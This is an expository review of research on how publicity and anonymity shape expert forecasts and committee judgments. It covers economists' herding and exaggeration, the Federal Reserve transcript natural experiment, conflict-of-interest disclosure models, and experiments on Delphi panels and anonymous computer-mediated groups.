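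Laster and colleagues show that competition for publicity can lead economists to give different forecasts even when they hold the same beliefs. In their model, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and for publicity. Forecasters win publicity by being right, but they must share it with anyone else who gave the same forecast.

Suppose 100 economists agree that growth will be 1% with probability 25%, 2% with probability 50%, and 3% with probability 25%. Those who forecast correctly share publicity worth $100,000 equally. If all 100 predict 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting $1,000, which is worth $500. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting the whole $100,000, which is worth $25,000. Economists will keep switching until 25 of them predict 1%, 50 predict 2% and 25 predict 3%, when every forecast is worth $1,000. A reader would think the economists disagreed about growth, although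 they all hold the same view. If employers also pay for accuracy, more of the economists will stay at 2%.

The model implies that forecasters whose employers most need publicity should be furthest from the consensus. To test this, Laster and colleagues analysed 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms and other organisations made for the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who rely on publicity to attract clients, were 0.82 percentage points from the consensus on average. Forecasters at industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, were 0.37 points away. Banks were also close to the consensus, while securities firms were further away. Type of employer explained 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus.

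It explained less than 1% of the variation in direction, so independent forecasters were not consistently more pessimistic or optimistic than the rest. This counts against the idea that forecasters predict what would suit their industry, and fits the idea that some wanted to be different in whichever direction was available.

Forecasters could also have been more accurate simply by copying the consensus. Only one of 38 organisations with long records beat the consensus over the whole period, and the consensus's typical error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. Independent forecasters had the largest errors. Laster and colleagues take the failure to copy as a sign that many forecasters had goals other than accuracy, but it might equally reflect overconfidence. An economist who thinks her model is better than everyone else's will ignore the consensus whether or not anyone prints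 her name. Economists also weren't randomly assigned to employers, so independent firms may have attracted people with unusual theories.

### Telling herding from shared information

Economists who look at the same statistics will make similar forecasts even if none of them cares what the others think. Weak private information makes honest forecasts more alike. Suppose an estimate based on public information has an error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If each economist's own evidence is equally reliable, honest forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the error in her own evidence has a standard deviation of 3 points, she should give that evidence a weight of only 10%, and the standard deviation of the forecasts falls to 0.3 points. A tight cluster of forecasts may therefore mean only that economists know little beyond what is public.

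Shared errors are also poor evidence of herding, because an oil shock after everyone has replied will make all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. In about half of the *Wall Street Journal* surveys, most forecasts of the Treasury bill rate erred in the same direction. Honest forecasts also vary less than outcomes, because they leave out whatever nobody could have foreseen.

A better test is whether a forecast's error can be predicted from the forecast itself. If economists report what they expect, their forecasts should be too high as often as too low, whatever number they give. In the earlier example, the economist expects growth of 3%. If she says 2.5% to protect her reputation, she will be half a point too low on average, and if she says 3.24% to win a contest, she will be about a quarter of a point too high. On average, growth will therefore exceed high forecasts when economists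 herd and fall short of them when they exaggerate. The test can still miss the crude "above" and "below" messages, which are uninformative but unbiased.

Most results for economic forecasters point to exaggeration. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) studied forecasts of the Treasury bill rate. Laster and colleagues report that when a forecaster in that study went 0.10 percentage points above the previous month's consensus, she was typically 0.056 to 0.079 points further off in that direction. More than half of her departure from the consensus was therefore an avoidable mistake.

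Marinovic and colleagues found something similar in 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published for the years 1972 to 2004. They estimated that the economists gave their private evidence a weight of about 0.27, compared with 0.13 for honest forecasters and about 0.32 for forecasters in a pure contest. The economists therefore behaved much more like contestants than like forecasters staying close to the consensus, although the calculation unrealistically treats all the forecasts as independent.

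Evidence on stock analysts is more mixed. Several studies of their earnings forecasts found exaggeration, but a study of their buy and sell recommendations found signs of herding. Younger analysts also seem to herd more, perhaps because they have more to lose from a conspicuous mistake.

None of this shows that economists stated numbers they did not believe. An economist who sincerely overrates her own model gives it too much weight and makes the same predictable errors as one who exaggerates on purpose. Marinovic and colleagues accept that overconfidence could explain their result. They also note that economists may start from different beliefs about the economy, which would make the paper's estimate of exaggeration too high.

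### How forecasters respond to news that everyone has seen

Gemmi and Valchev tried to separate strategic behavior from psychological bias by comparing how forecasters respond to different kinds of news. Forecasters who are prone to overreacting should overreact to all news, while those who want to stand out should give too much weight to their own evidence and too little to news their rivals have also seen, because shared news pulls everyone's forecasts together.

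They tested this on the Philadelphia survey, using the previous quarter's consensus as the shared news. Forecasters did give that consensus too little weight and their other information too much. The forecasters also underreacted to official economic data, though less strongly. That difference fits the strategic explanation, because the previous consensus shows what rivals think as well as where the economy is heading.

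Overconfidence in one's own methods remains a possible explanation. An economist who overrates her own model, but not news in general, will also give too little weight to everything else, including the consensus. The test rules out indiscriminate overreaction to news much more convincingly than it rules out this kind of overconfidence.

A comparison with the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts helps with this problem. The Fed's staff prepare these forecasts for its interest-rate decisions, and the public sees them only about five years later, so the staff have little to gain from standing out. Gemmi and Valchev found no sign that the staff overreacted or underreacted to either kind of news. This is probably the best evidence that competition for attention distorts forecasts. However, the comparison is still between different people, and a large staff producing one agreed forecast may correct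 individual members' overconfidence.

Their argument also depends on forecasters copying their published numbers into the Philadelphia survey, and this copying undermines the comparison between Lamont and Stark. If forecasters gave the survey honest numbers instead, the bias in those numbers would have to reflect what they actually believed.

If Gemmi and Valchev are right, strategic behavior makes individual forecasts less accurate but their average more accurate. Suppose each economist has three equally reliable guides to growth: its usual level, a public signal and her own model. An economist who forecasts honestly gives each a weight of one third. One with a moderate desire to stand out gives her own model a half and each of the others a quarter. If each guide has an average squared error of 1, the squared error of her forecast rises from 0.33 to 0.38. Averaging across a big group largely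 cancels out the errors in private models but not those in shared information, so the squared error of the consensus falls from 0.22 to 0.13.

Gemmi and Valchev estimate from the survey data that strategic incentives make the consensus 30 to 100% more precise than the average of forecasters' true beliefs, and that those beliefs are 20 to 80% less spread out than the published forecasts. A business that relies on the consensus may therefore benefit from these incentives, but one that relies on a single forecaster, or treats the range of forecasts as a measure of real disagreement, will be misled.

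## What happened when committee members' words were published

Named and anonymous surveys of economists may attract different people. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, allows a cleaner comparison of the same people before and after a change in publicity. In 1993, members of its rate-setting committee learned that the public would eventually read what they said in private meetings. The transcripts record arguments and preferred interest rates, not probabilities. They show how publicity changes what experts are willing to say in a discussion, which is related to, but different from, how it changes the probabilities they state.

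### How the transcripts came to light

The Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington, one of whom is the chair, and the presidents of the 12 regional banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reports that staff recorded over the tapes but kept a nearly verbatim typed transcript.

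Most members learned this in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. Fed chair Alan Greenspan had told Congress that publishing members' half-formed ideas would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". But the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay. Members expected transcripts of future meetings to be released on the same terms, and the committee formally adopted that policy in February 1995.

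Economists call this a natural experiment because outside events, not the researchers or the members, changed the conditions. The change surprised most members, and the old transcripts show how they talked when they thought no outsider would read their words. The five-year publication delay also makes the results easier to interpret, because remarks that old can't move markets, so members had to worry mainly about their reputations. Members had always heard one another speak, so publication took away only their anonymity to the public.

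It was not a randomised experiment, however. During the same years, the economy changed, President Clinton appointed more academic economists as governors, and Fed staff began to edit the transcripts lightly. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effects of these other changes.

### Less open disagreement

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree. They looked at whether members disagreed with Greenspan aloud in 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, rather than at formal votes, because members often argue against a decision and then vote for it. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found that 22% of the recommendations members voiced between 1970 and 2008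 differed from the final decision, compared with 7% of formal votes. Meade and Stasavage found that spoken dissent became less common after the change.

In their estimates for 1970 to 2008, Iaryczower and colleagues counted a member as disagreeing if her preferred interest rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. Governors disagreed 29% of the time when they thought their discussions were private. With publication, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among presidents, after adjustment for economic conditions.

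Some of the disagreement may have moved outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. There is no similar account of visits to the regional presidents, which might help explain why the governors' disagreement fell further. Governors cast 208 of the 449 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of the 76 after 1993. Calomiris (2020) also describes members settling potentially embarrassing disputes outside the meeting. If the arguments continued in private, the committee lost less than the transcripts suggest.

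### Newer and longer-serving members

Hansen and colleagues compared members within the same meeting to separate the effect of publication from changes in the economy. A recession or a new editing policy affects everyone's transcript, but newcomers have more of their reputation left to build than members who have spent decades at the Fed. If reputation matters, publication should have changed newcomers' behaviour more. They followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 over the four years on either side of that date, and measured experience as years working in the Federal Reserve system.

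They also split each meeting into two parts. In the first, members gave assessments of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Extra preparation should show up mostly in the first part and conformity in the second. To measure what people talked about, the economists used a statistical model that sorted the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade.

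The table shows how newer members changed after 1993 compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience. Each figure is a percentage of the committee's average before the change.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data | +24% | No clear change |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
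| Overlap with colleagues' topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Once members' words were published, newcomers seem to have brought more figures and more topics of their own to meetings. But after Greenspan spoke in a meeting, they asked fewer questions, covered a narrower range of subjects and sounded more like everyone else. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication increased both preparation and conformity.

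The evidence for each is weaker than the table suggests. The 3.5% change in dissent is small, and it comes from a model that predicts dissent from the topics a member discussed. When the economists used the hand-coded record of spoken dissent instead, newcomers' behaviour did not clearly change. The drop in questions is much larger, but it could partly reflect preparation, because someone who reads out a prepared statement will ask fewer questions.

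To check their results, the economists repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by an estimated 47.5% after that false date, almost exactly as much as after the real change, although the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The rise after the real change may therefore be noise rather than a sign of preparation. The other signs of preparation, newcomers' time on data and their use of numbers in the policy discussion, are more credible because they showed no such rise around the false date.

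### Whether the committee's judgments improved

Hansen and colleagues weighed preparation against conformity by measuring members' influence, using a method similar to the one that ranks web pages by who links to them. A member counted as influential if other members, especially influential ones, later took up the topics she had raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence on the committee in the next meeting rose by 1% to 6% relative to veterans', depending on the measure, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. The economists infer that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, though they don't claim that monetary policy improved.

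Newcomers can look influential on this measure when they have only conformed, if they switch to the topics that everyone else discusses and the committee discusses much the same topics next time. The results within a single meeting are less open to this objection, because they compare what the committee said later that day with newcomers' opening assessments, which had become more distinctive. Within meetings, newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose by 2 to 7%, but the evidence that they influenced Greenspan was weak.

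Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy directly, using a model in which each member sees some evidence about whether the economy needs higher or lower rates, has a bias in one direction, and wants to look like an expert. They estimate that publication made correct recommendations more likely in recessions and less likely in booms, with a net benefit. In their model, members respond to publicity mostly by suppressing their biases, because an expert would not have any, and the benefit of this outweighs the harm from conformity.

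That result would be encouraging, but it depends heavily on the model, because nobody observes which interest rate was correct. The economists infer it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' own recommendations. Their simpler comparisons also suggest that members had more than one audience in mind. Once their words were to be published, regional presidents became more responsive to unemployment in their own districts. When local unemployment went from 3 points below the national rate to about 3 points above it, a typical president went from wanting an interest rate 0.14 percentage points above the committee's choice to wanting one 0.14 points below it.

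### A committee in the laboratory

Experimenters can set a question whose answer they know. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016; journal version 2018) reports an experiment that put 132 students in Zurich into groups of two voters and an observer. The voters had to decide whether a jar was blue or red, with both colours equally likely. A quarter of voters, chosen at random, were well informed and received a ball that always matched the jar. The others received a ball that matched it 55% of the time. Each voter knew how reliable their own ball was. The two voters announced a colour to each other, chatted for 90 seconds and voted, and the group chose red only if both voted for it.

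The observer stated a probability that each voter was well informed, and the higher that probability, the more the voter earned. Voters earned nothing for a correct decision. The observer's pay depended mostly on a version of the Brier score. In some sessions the observer saw only the group's decision, in others also the individual votes, and in others the votes and the whole conversation.

| What the observer saw | Errors, blue jar | Errors, red jar | Errors overall |
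|---|---|---|---|
| Group decision only | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Individual votes | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| Votes and conversation | 16% | 51% | 33% |

When the observer could see only the decision, 92% of voters told their partner how well informed they were, and almost all told the truth. When the observer could also read the conversation, only half said anything about how well informed they were. Four-fifths of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false.

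Publicity also made people more likely to stick to their first answer. Suppose a poorly informed voter has a blue ball, and her partner claims to be well informed and says red. When only the group decision was visible, such voters always switched to red. When everything was visible, they switched 47% of the time. Even though some partners falsely claimed to be well informed, the partner's colour would have been right about 73% of the time if partners reported the colour of their balls honestly. But well-informed voters had no reason to switch, so switching made a voter look poorly informed. When the two still disagreed, the group decision defaulted to blue, which explains why publicity reduced errors when the jar was blue and nearly doubled them when it was red.

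This looks like the opposite of what happened at the Fed, where newcomers moved towards their colleagues. The students knew how well informed they were, but the Fed's newcomers may have been unsure of their own ability, which could explain the difference. In reputation models of economic forecasters, such uncertainty is a reason to play safe. The newcomers also had a powerful chair who spoke first.

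The experiment doesn't directly test the Fed's reform, because the Fed already published individual votes before 1993. The closest comparison is between the last two rows of the table, and that difference is small enough to be chance. Most of the harm came from letting the observer see votes, partly because about a fifth of well-informed voters then lied to their partners about their colour, apparently to avoid sharing the credit. The students also had nothing to prepare, so the experiment could not show the main benefit that Hansen and colleagues found.

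### Publishing advice and publishing results

Andrea Prat, one of the economists behind the Fed study, had already argued in 2005 that it matters whether the public sees an expert's decisions or how those decisions turned out. As Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) summarise the distinction in *Anonymous Accountability*, showing the decisions can do harm in a way that showing the outcomes does not, because an expert whose actions are visible will imitate what a good expert is expected to do.

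An invented example shows how this can happen. An adviser reviews new drugs, 70% of which are safe. Half of all advisers are always right, and the rest are right 60% of the time. She doesn't know which kind she is. Her evidence suggests that a drug is unsafe, and given everything she knows, there is a 63% chance that it is.

Suppose readers see only her advice and assume it matches her evidence. Mediocre advisers raise more alarms than excellent ones, so readers will put the chance that she is excellent at 39% if she says "unsafe" and 56% if she says "safe". She therefore protects her reputation by saying "safe", even though she thinks that is probably wrong. Now suppose readers also find out whether the drug was safe. If she was wrong, they will know that she is mediocre. If she was right, they will put the chance that she is excellent at 63%. Her expected reputation is then 39% if she reports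 her evidence and 23% if she doesn't.

The Fed's five-year delay in publishing transcripts may therefore have an unintended advantage. By then, readers know what happened to inflation and employment and can judge a member's words against it, though they still can't know what would have happened at a different interest rate.

### How naming a conflict of interest can excuse an expert

Lukyanov and Salakhov study a panel whose members always sign their reports. These experts can have conflicts of interest, such as payments from a drug's manufacturer or an employer with a well-known house view. An auditor can publish each expert's conflict, only the number of experts who lean each way, or nothing. The experts know the rule in advance, submit sealed yes-or-no reports, and learn nothing about the rest of the panel until the reports are final. Later everyone finds out the right answer, and the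 public revises its opinion of each expert's ability.

An expert whose evidence conflicts with her interests harms those interests if she reports it, perhaps by annoying a sponsor. She reports it only if she expects a large enough gain in reputation. In the model, this gain is smallest when everyone knows about her conflict of interest. Readers who know of her ties to the sponsor learn little about her ability when she sides with the sponsor, since a biased expert of any ability would have done the same. Disclosure makes her report less persuasive, but it also gives her an excuse for siding with the sponsor.

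The table applies the model's formulas to an example in which half of experts are right 90% of the time, half are right 60% of the time, and experts report evidence against their interest in only one case out of ten. Readers start with a 50% probability that an expert is one of the better ones, and the table shows the probability they give afterwards.

| What the expert did | Her conflict is named | All conflicts are secret |
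|---|---|---|
| Reported her evidence and was right | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| Reported her evidence and was wrong | 20.0% | 48.4% |
| Followed her interest and was right | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| Followed her interest and was wrong | 49.2% | 48.4% |

The committee member's evidence is right three times out of four. If her conflict of interest is public, her expected reputation is 50.0% if she reports the evidence and 49.6% if she follows her interest, so she gains only 0.4 points by reporting the evidence. If conflicts are secret, she gains 1.5 points, because a wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

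Publishing only the vote count works even better in a large panel. Suppose six of 12 experts have an interest in approving a drug, but only five vote to approve it. If conflicts are public, readers can tell that at least one expert voted against her interest. They can't tell which one, so all seven who voted to reject the drug get some credit if rejection proves right. Nobody can use her own conflict as an excuse.

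Lukyanov and Salakhov summarise the incentives under naming conflicts, keeping them secret and publishing the count as the ratio 1:4:5. The ratio applies to a large panel in which almost everyone follows their interest. If experts become slightly more candid, the reputational reward for candour grows four times as fast when conflicts are secret as when they are named, and five times as fast when the count is published. The ratio compares these growth rates, not how honest experts would be. The gap between naming and secrecy shrinks as candour becomes more common, and disappears once everyone reports their evidence.

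Panel size matters a great deal. For N experts, the incentive from publishing the count, as a multiple of the incentive under secrecy, is

5/4 − 5/(2N) + (N + 5)/(N × 2^(N+1)).

This is 0.58 for three experts, just over 1 for ten and 1.20 for fifty. With fewer than ten experts, secrecy gives the stronger incentive.

Secrecy, though, keeps readers from allowing for the panel's bias, whereas the count lets them do so. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for any given level of candour, the named reports and the count are as informative about the right answer as a full list of conflicts would be. They also show that, for some combinations of career stakes and private costs, the count can sustain some candour when the other two rules sustain none. But everyone may still follow their own interest under the count.

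Nobody has tested this in a real panel, and the exact ratio depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that experts are equally likely to lean either way, independently of one another, and don't know how able they are. It also assumes that their conflicts of interest start out secret, which is unrealistic for a scientist whose funding is listed in her papers or an economist whose employer is publicly known.

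The most important assumption is that the truth eventually becomes known. If it never does, the ratio becomes 0:0:3. Under naming or secrecy, a small increase in candour then creates no reputational reward for candour, because nothing shows whether the candid expert was right. Under the count it still creates some, because readers can compare the reports with the panel's known leanings and so use the experts as a rough check on one another. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove this only for panels in which candour is rare, and they do not show that the reward would be enough to make experts report honestly.

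## Experiments that isolate anonymity in Delphi and nominal groups

The Federal Reserve's committee members always knew who had said what, whereas members of a Delphi panel answer privately and see one another's answers without names, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in front of the others. Delphi groups have often given more accurate answers than ordinary meetings, but they differ from meetings in several ways besides anonymity. Experiments that varied only anonymity found that it often made people more critical of one another's ideas, but found no sign that it improved the group's decisions.

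### Private answers and repeated rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s to pool experts' opinions on questions that data could not settle. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists its three features as anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a group answer calculated from the individual ones.

Delphi panellists first fill in a questionnaire on their own. The organiser then sends everyone the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and panellists reconsider their own. In the classic procedure described in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978), those with unusual answers also write a justification, which the organiser circulates in the next round. The rounds continue until answers change little, and the final median usually serves as the group's answer.

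This arrangement normally keeps panellists anonymous to each other but not to the organiser, who has to know who gave which answer in order to return people's earlier answers to them or ask the outliers for reasons. The request for reasons makes disagreeing slightly more work. If the middle half of the answers runs from 0.10 to 0.40, someone who believes the probability is 0.60 can avoid writing an explanation by answering 0.40.

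Panels usually converge over the rounds, but convergence by itself does not make the group's answer more accurate. Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. If everyone moves halfway to the median, the spread halves, but the median stays at 0.20 and is no more accurate. If instead the expert who said 0.60 points out something the others missed, and the two who said 0.10 and 0.20 both move to 0.35, the median rises to 0.35. Dalkey found that how far people moved between rounds depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the median, so they were not just moving toward the group's answer.

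In the nominal group technique, members meet in one room. They write down their ideas or estimates in silence, share them aloud in turn, discuss them and then vote privately. Everyone knows who proposed each idea or estimate, but not how the other members voted.

| | Ordinary meeting | Delphi | Nominal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Usually spoken | Private | Private |
| Exchange of views | Free discussion | Summary figures, sometimes with written reasons | Sharing in turn, then discussion |
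| Names during the exchange | Known | Hidden | Known |
| Final answers | Often open | Private | Private |
| Group's answer | Consensus or vote | Median or average | Total of private votes |

### Delphi's record against meetings

Dalkey's experiments at RAND used students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, and questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to estimate them.

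In one experiment, ten graduate students formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten through four rounds of Delphi questionnaires. The Delphi answer was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion answer on 7. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The discussions were more orderly than most meetings, because the students had to list everything they knew and try several ways of working out each answer.

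In a second experiment, 23 people used both methods in sequence. After they saw the medians and quartiles from the first round, the group's median improved on 8 of 20 questions and got worse on 4. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered again, and the median improved on 9 questions and got worse on 8. Dalkey took this as further evidence that discussion adds little. But discussion always came second, so the feedback may already have corrected the easiest mistakes.

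Campbell's study, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, produced the most lopsided result. Dalkey reports that the Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices and the groups that held meetings on 2. O'Brien objects that Campbell put the meetings at a disadvantage by leaving them without a leader and holding them to Delphi's timetable.

O'Brien's review of later comparisons found no consistent winner. In one study Delphi gave more accurate estimates than a committee, and in another it produced more and better ideas than free discussion. In a third, face-to-face groups did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. Delphi also failed to beat discussion in an experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, but participants read one another's written feedback while sitting in the same room, so the experiment was a poor test of the method.

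None of this shows what anonymity contributes. Delphi panelists also answer before hearing anyone else, see a statistical summary, can revise several times and never have to wait for a turn to speak. Any of these could improve the result even if every answer carried a name. OBrien mentions a variant called "embedded Delphi" that drops anonymity altogether, so a signed Delphi is possible. The obvious experiment would randomly assign panels to signed and unsigned versions of the same questionnaire, but the comparisons with meetings did not do this.

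Comparing Delphi with nominal groups helps isolate anonymity, because both methods start with private answers and end with a calculated result. Miner compared the two, along with a discussion in which a leader kept the group on the problem, using a problem that needed a technically accurate solution. According to OBrien, Delphi ranked last for solution quality. On a combined measure of quality and acceptance, Delphi was clearly worse than the led discussion, but the gap between Delphi and the nominal process could have been chance. These results don't support the idea that hiding names during the exchange produces better solutions. They don't refute it either, because Delphi panellists also lost the chance to talk, which could have cancelled out a benefit from anonymity.

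O'Brien also counted 19 studies that compared signed with unsigned questionnaires. Thirteen found no difference in the answers, and most of the other six concluded that the difference had little practical importance. But an ordinary questionnaire has no panel, so these studies mostly concern anonymity towards the organiser. To test anonymity within a group, researchers used computer-based discussions, where the software could show or hide names without changing anything else.

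### Managers who used pen names

In *Experiments in group decision making, 3*, Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson (1989) had managers at a large, conservative corporation discuss "choice dilemmas" by computer in groups of five, either under their real names or under pen names. In a typical choice dilemma, someone must choose between a safe option and a more attractive but riskier one, and participants state the lowest probability of success at which they would recommend the risk. That probability measures their appetite for risk, not their belief about what will happen.

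Groups using pen names made significantly more cautious choices than groups using real names. They also tended to participate more, share the discussion more equally and disagree less about the final choice, but these differences could have been due to chance. Neither kind of group showed much rude or uninhibited behaviour.

If anonymity frees people from the group, pen names should have made these managers bolder, not more cautious, because their company's culture already favoured caution. Hiltz and colleagues suggest that the pen names instead made managers think of themselves less as individuals and follow the norms they shared. McLeod (1997), in *A Comprehensive Model of Anonymity in Computer-Supported Group Decision Making*, offers another explanation. The managers already knew one another, so they may have doubted that pen names would protect them and taken extra care to give respectable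 answers. That could explain why pen names failed to make anyone bolder, but it is less clear why managers who doubted their anonymity would be more cautious than managers who had none.

Perhaps the pen names freed managers who privately preferred caution from some pressure to look decisive in front of colleagues. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from others, because the decision had no right answer and nobody knows what the managers would have chosen on their own. It does show that anonymity can change a group's decision without moving it away from the prevailing culture.

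### More criticism and no better decisions

*Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) provides the largest body of evidence, combining 12 experiments on software for group decisions with 1,432 people in 332 groups. Most of the experiments compared signed comments with anonymous ones in newly formed groups that met for no more than 30 or 40 minutes.

The table gives each effect as a correlation, where a positive figure means anonymous groups scored higher. The last column gives the same effect in standard deviations, assuming equal numbers of anonymous and named groups.

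| Measure | Experiments | Groups | Correlation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 8 | 220 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Original solutions | 10 | 298 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Total statements | 9 | 197 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Critical remarks | 6 | 160 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| Satisfaction | 7 | 223 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Participants' ratings of effectiveness | 3 | 65 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

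Anonymity had essentially no effect on decision quality. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.12, so the data are hard to reconcile with an average benefit of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Anonymity could still have a small benefit, or a larger one in kinds of groups these experiments did not include.

Earlier reviews found that groups using such software made better decisions than groups without it. Postmes and Lea conclude that anonymity was probably not the reason. The software also gave discussions more structure and let everyone type at once instead of waiting to speak. Delphi's advantage over meetings may have a similar explanation, since it too replaces free conversation with a fixed procedure.

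Anonymity had a clearer effect on participation. Anonymous groups said a little more and criticised one another a lot more, though the effect on criticism varied greatly between experiments. The correlation between anonymity and criticism was 0.68 where members could see one another and 0.19 where they could not. One passage in the paper swaps the two sets of experiments, but its table and conclusion support this reading. Jessup and Tansik tested both conditions in a single experiment and found that anonymity made people more critical when they sat together and less critical when they worked apart. Delphi panellists usually work apart, so anonymity may not encourage them to criticise one another frankly.

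More criticism might produce better ideas. In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups* (Connolly, Jessup and Valacich, 1990), a confederate of the researchers typed either supportive or critical comments into the discussion. Anonymous groups with a critical confederate produced the most original solutions and the most comments. McLeod judged that brainstorming research as a whole favoured anonymity, but when Postmes and Lea pooled the results, the gain in original solutions was small enough that it could have been due to chance. *The effect of anonymity on electronic meetings* (Aiken and Rebman, 2000) compared real names, pseudonyms and no names in discussions of a fairly uncontroversial topic. It found no significant difference in comments per person or in satisfaction, perhaps because people have little to gain from anonymity when nobody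 minds what they say.

Brainstorming is also a poor model of forecasting, because the group doesn't have to settle on an answer. McLeod found only four published experiments on anonymity in groups that made a choice together, and only one, by George and colleagues, measured the quality of the decision. Student groups in that experiment listed possible solutions, merged them into one list and voted. Anonymity had no overall effect on the discussion or the quality of the decision.

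The evidence on probabilities is even thinner. None of these experiments asked experts for the probability of a future event, randomly varied whether fellow panellists could see their names, and then scored the answers. The participants were mostly students, and the managers in the pen-name experiment stated how much risk they would accept.

### Whether anonymity weakens the group's influence

Research on groups in general gives little support to Delphi's designers, who expected anonymity to reduce conformity. Postmes and Lea cite Postmes and Spears's earlier analysis of 60 studies, which found that anonymity did not reliably make people ignore group norms and could strengthen the group's influence. Their explanation is that people who cannot see one another as individuals may think of themselves mainly as members of the group. This would fit both the cautious managers and Deutsch and Gerard's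 students, many of whom conformed from behind partitions.

Some Delphi experiments show directly that reported group results can influence panellists even when answers are anonymous. OBrien describes three in which organisers gave panellists made-up results from the first round, and the average answer in the second round moved towards the false figures. The panellists had no colleague to please, so they presumably treated the invented median as evidence. That would be reasonable if the median were real, but it means an organiser's mistake can sway a panel as easily as a domineering member can sway a meeting.

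Consensus doesn't seem to depend much on names either. Siegel and colleagues had groups of students discuss choice dilemmas by computer from separate places, and anonymity affected neither the discussion nor the decision. But terminal numbers labelled each person's comments, so the students could still follow who was arguing for what. *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (McLeod, 2000) reports a later laboratory study in which anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus. Anonymous groups wrote more persuasive messages, spent more effort on managing the discussion and found ways to label one another. They were apparently trying to replace the information they would have got from names.

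Kahai, Avolio and Sosik (1995), in *Meeting Impacts of Two Types of EMS Anonymity and Initial Difference*, separate source anonymity, where people know who is in the group but not who wrote which comment, from participant anonymity, where they don't know who is in the group either. A Delphi panel has only source anonymity if its organiser circulates the membership list, and both kinds if the list is secret. The experiment suggested that hiding the membership can have a different effect from hiding who wrote each comment, not just a stronger one, because the two can differ in how much they make people think about the group as a group.

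*Effects of source and participant anonymity and difference in initial opinions* (Kahai, Avolio and Sosik, 1998) reports that the effects of anonymity on participation, satisfaction and agreement after discussion depended on the type of anonymity and on whether members had disagreed at the start. Reduced inhibition, the usual explanation, did not seem to account for the effect on participation. If initial disagreement matters in the same way for expert panels, results from a panel that already agrees will not carry over to one that is divided.

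People may also feel less anonymous than they are. In a study by Wilson and Jessup that McLeod describes, 76% of anonymous participants said they could not tell who had written which comment, yet 82% were unsure whether others could. Hayne and colleagues found that members of anonymous groups who already knew one another readily guessed who had written what, but were usually wrong. An expert on a small panel might reasonably worry that colleagues could recognise her favourite argument or blame her for somebody else's.

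### Showing a panellist's role instead of a name

Later Delphi experiments have tended to vary features other than anonymity. *The Impact of Panel Composition and Topic on Stakeholder Perspectives* describes a RAND study that put health professionals and patients on separate or mixed panels but kept the discussion anonymous. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, varied the number and diversity of the opinions that forecasters saw. The number affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, but not how much the forecasts improved. A study of anonymity would also need to measure these two outcomes separately.

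The closest thing to a randomised test of disclosure in real Delphi panels disclosed ratings by role and kept individuals anonymous to one another. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) worked with patients and health professionals who were choosing what to measure in surgical trials or what to tell patients before an operation. About 675 people completed both rounds, rating the importance of each item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, some saw a summary of their own group's ratings only, while others saw separate summaries for patients and professionals.

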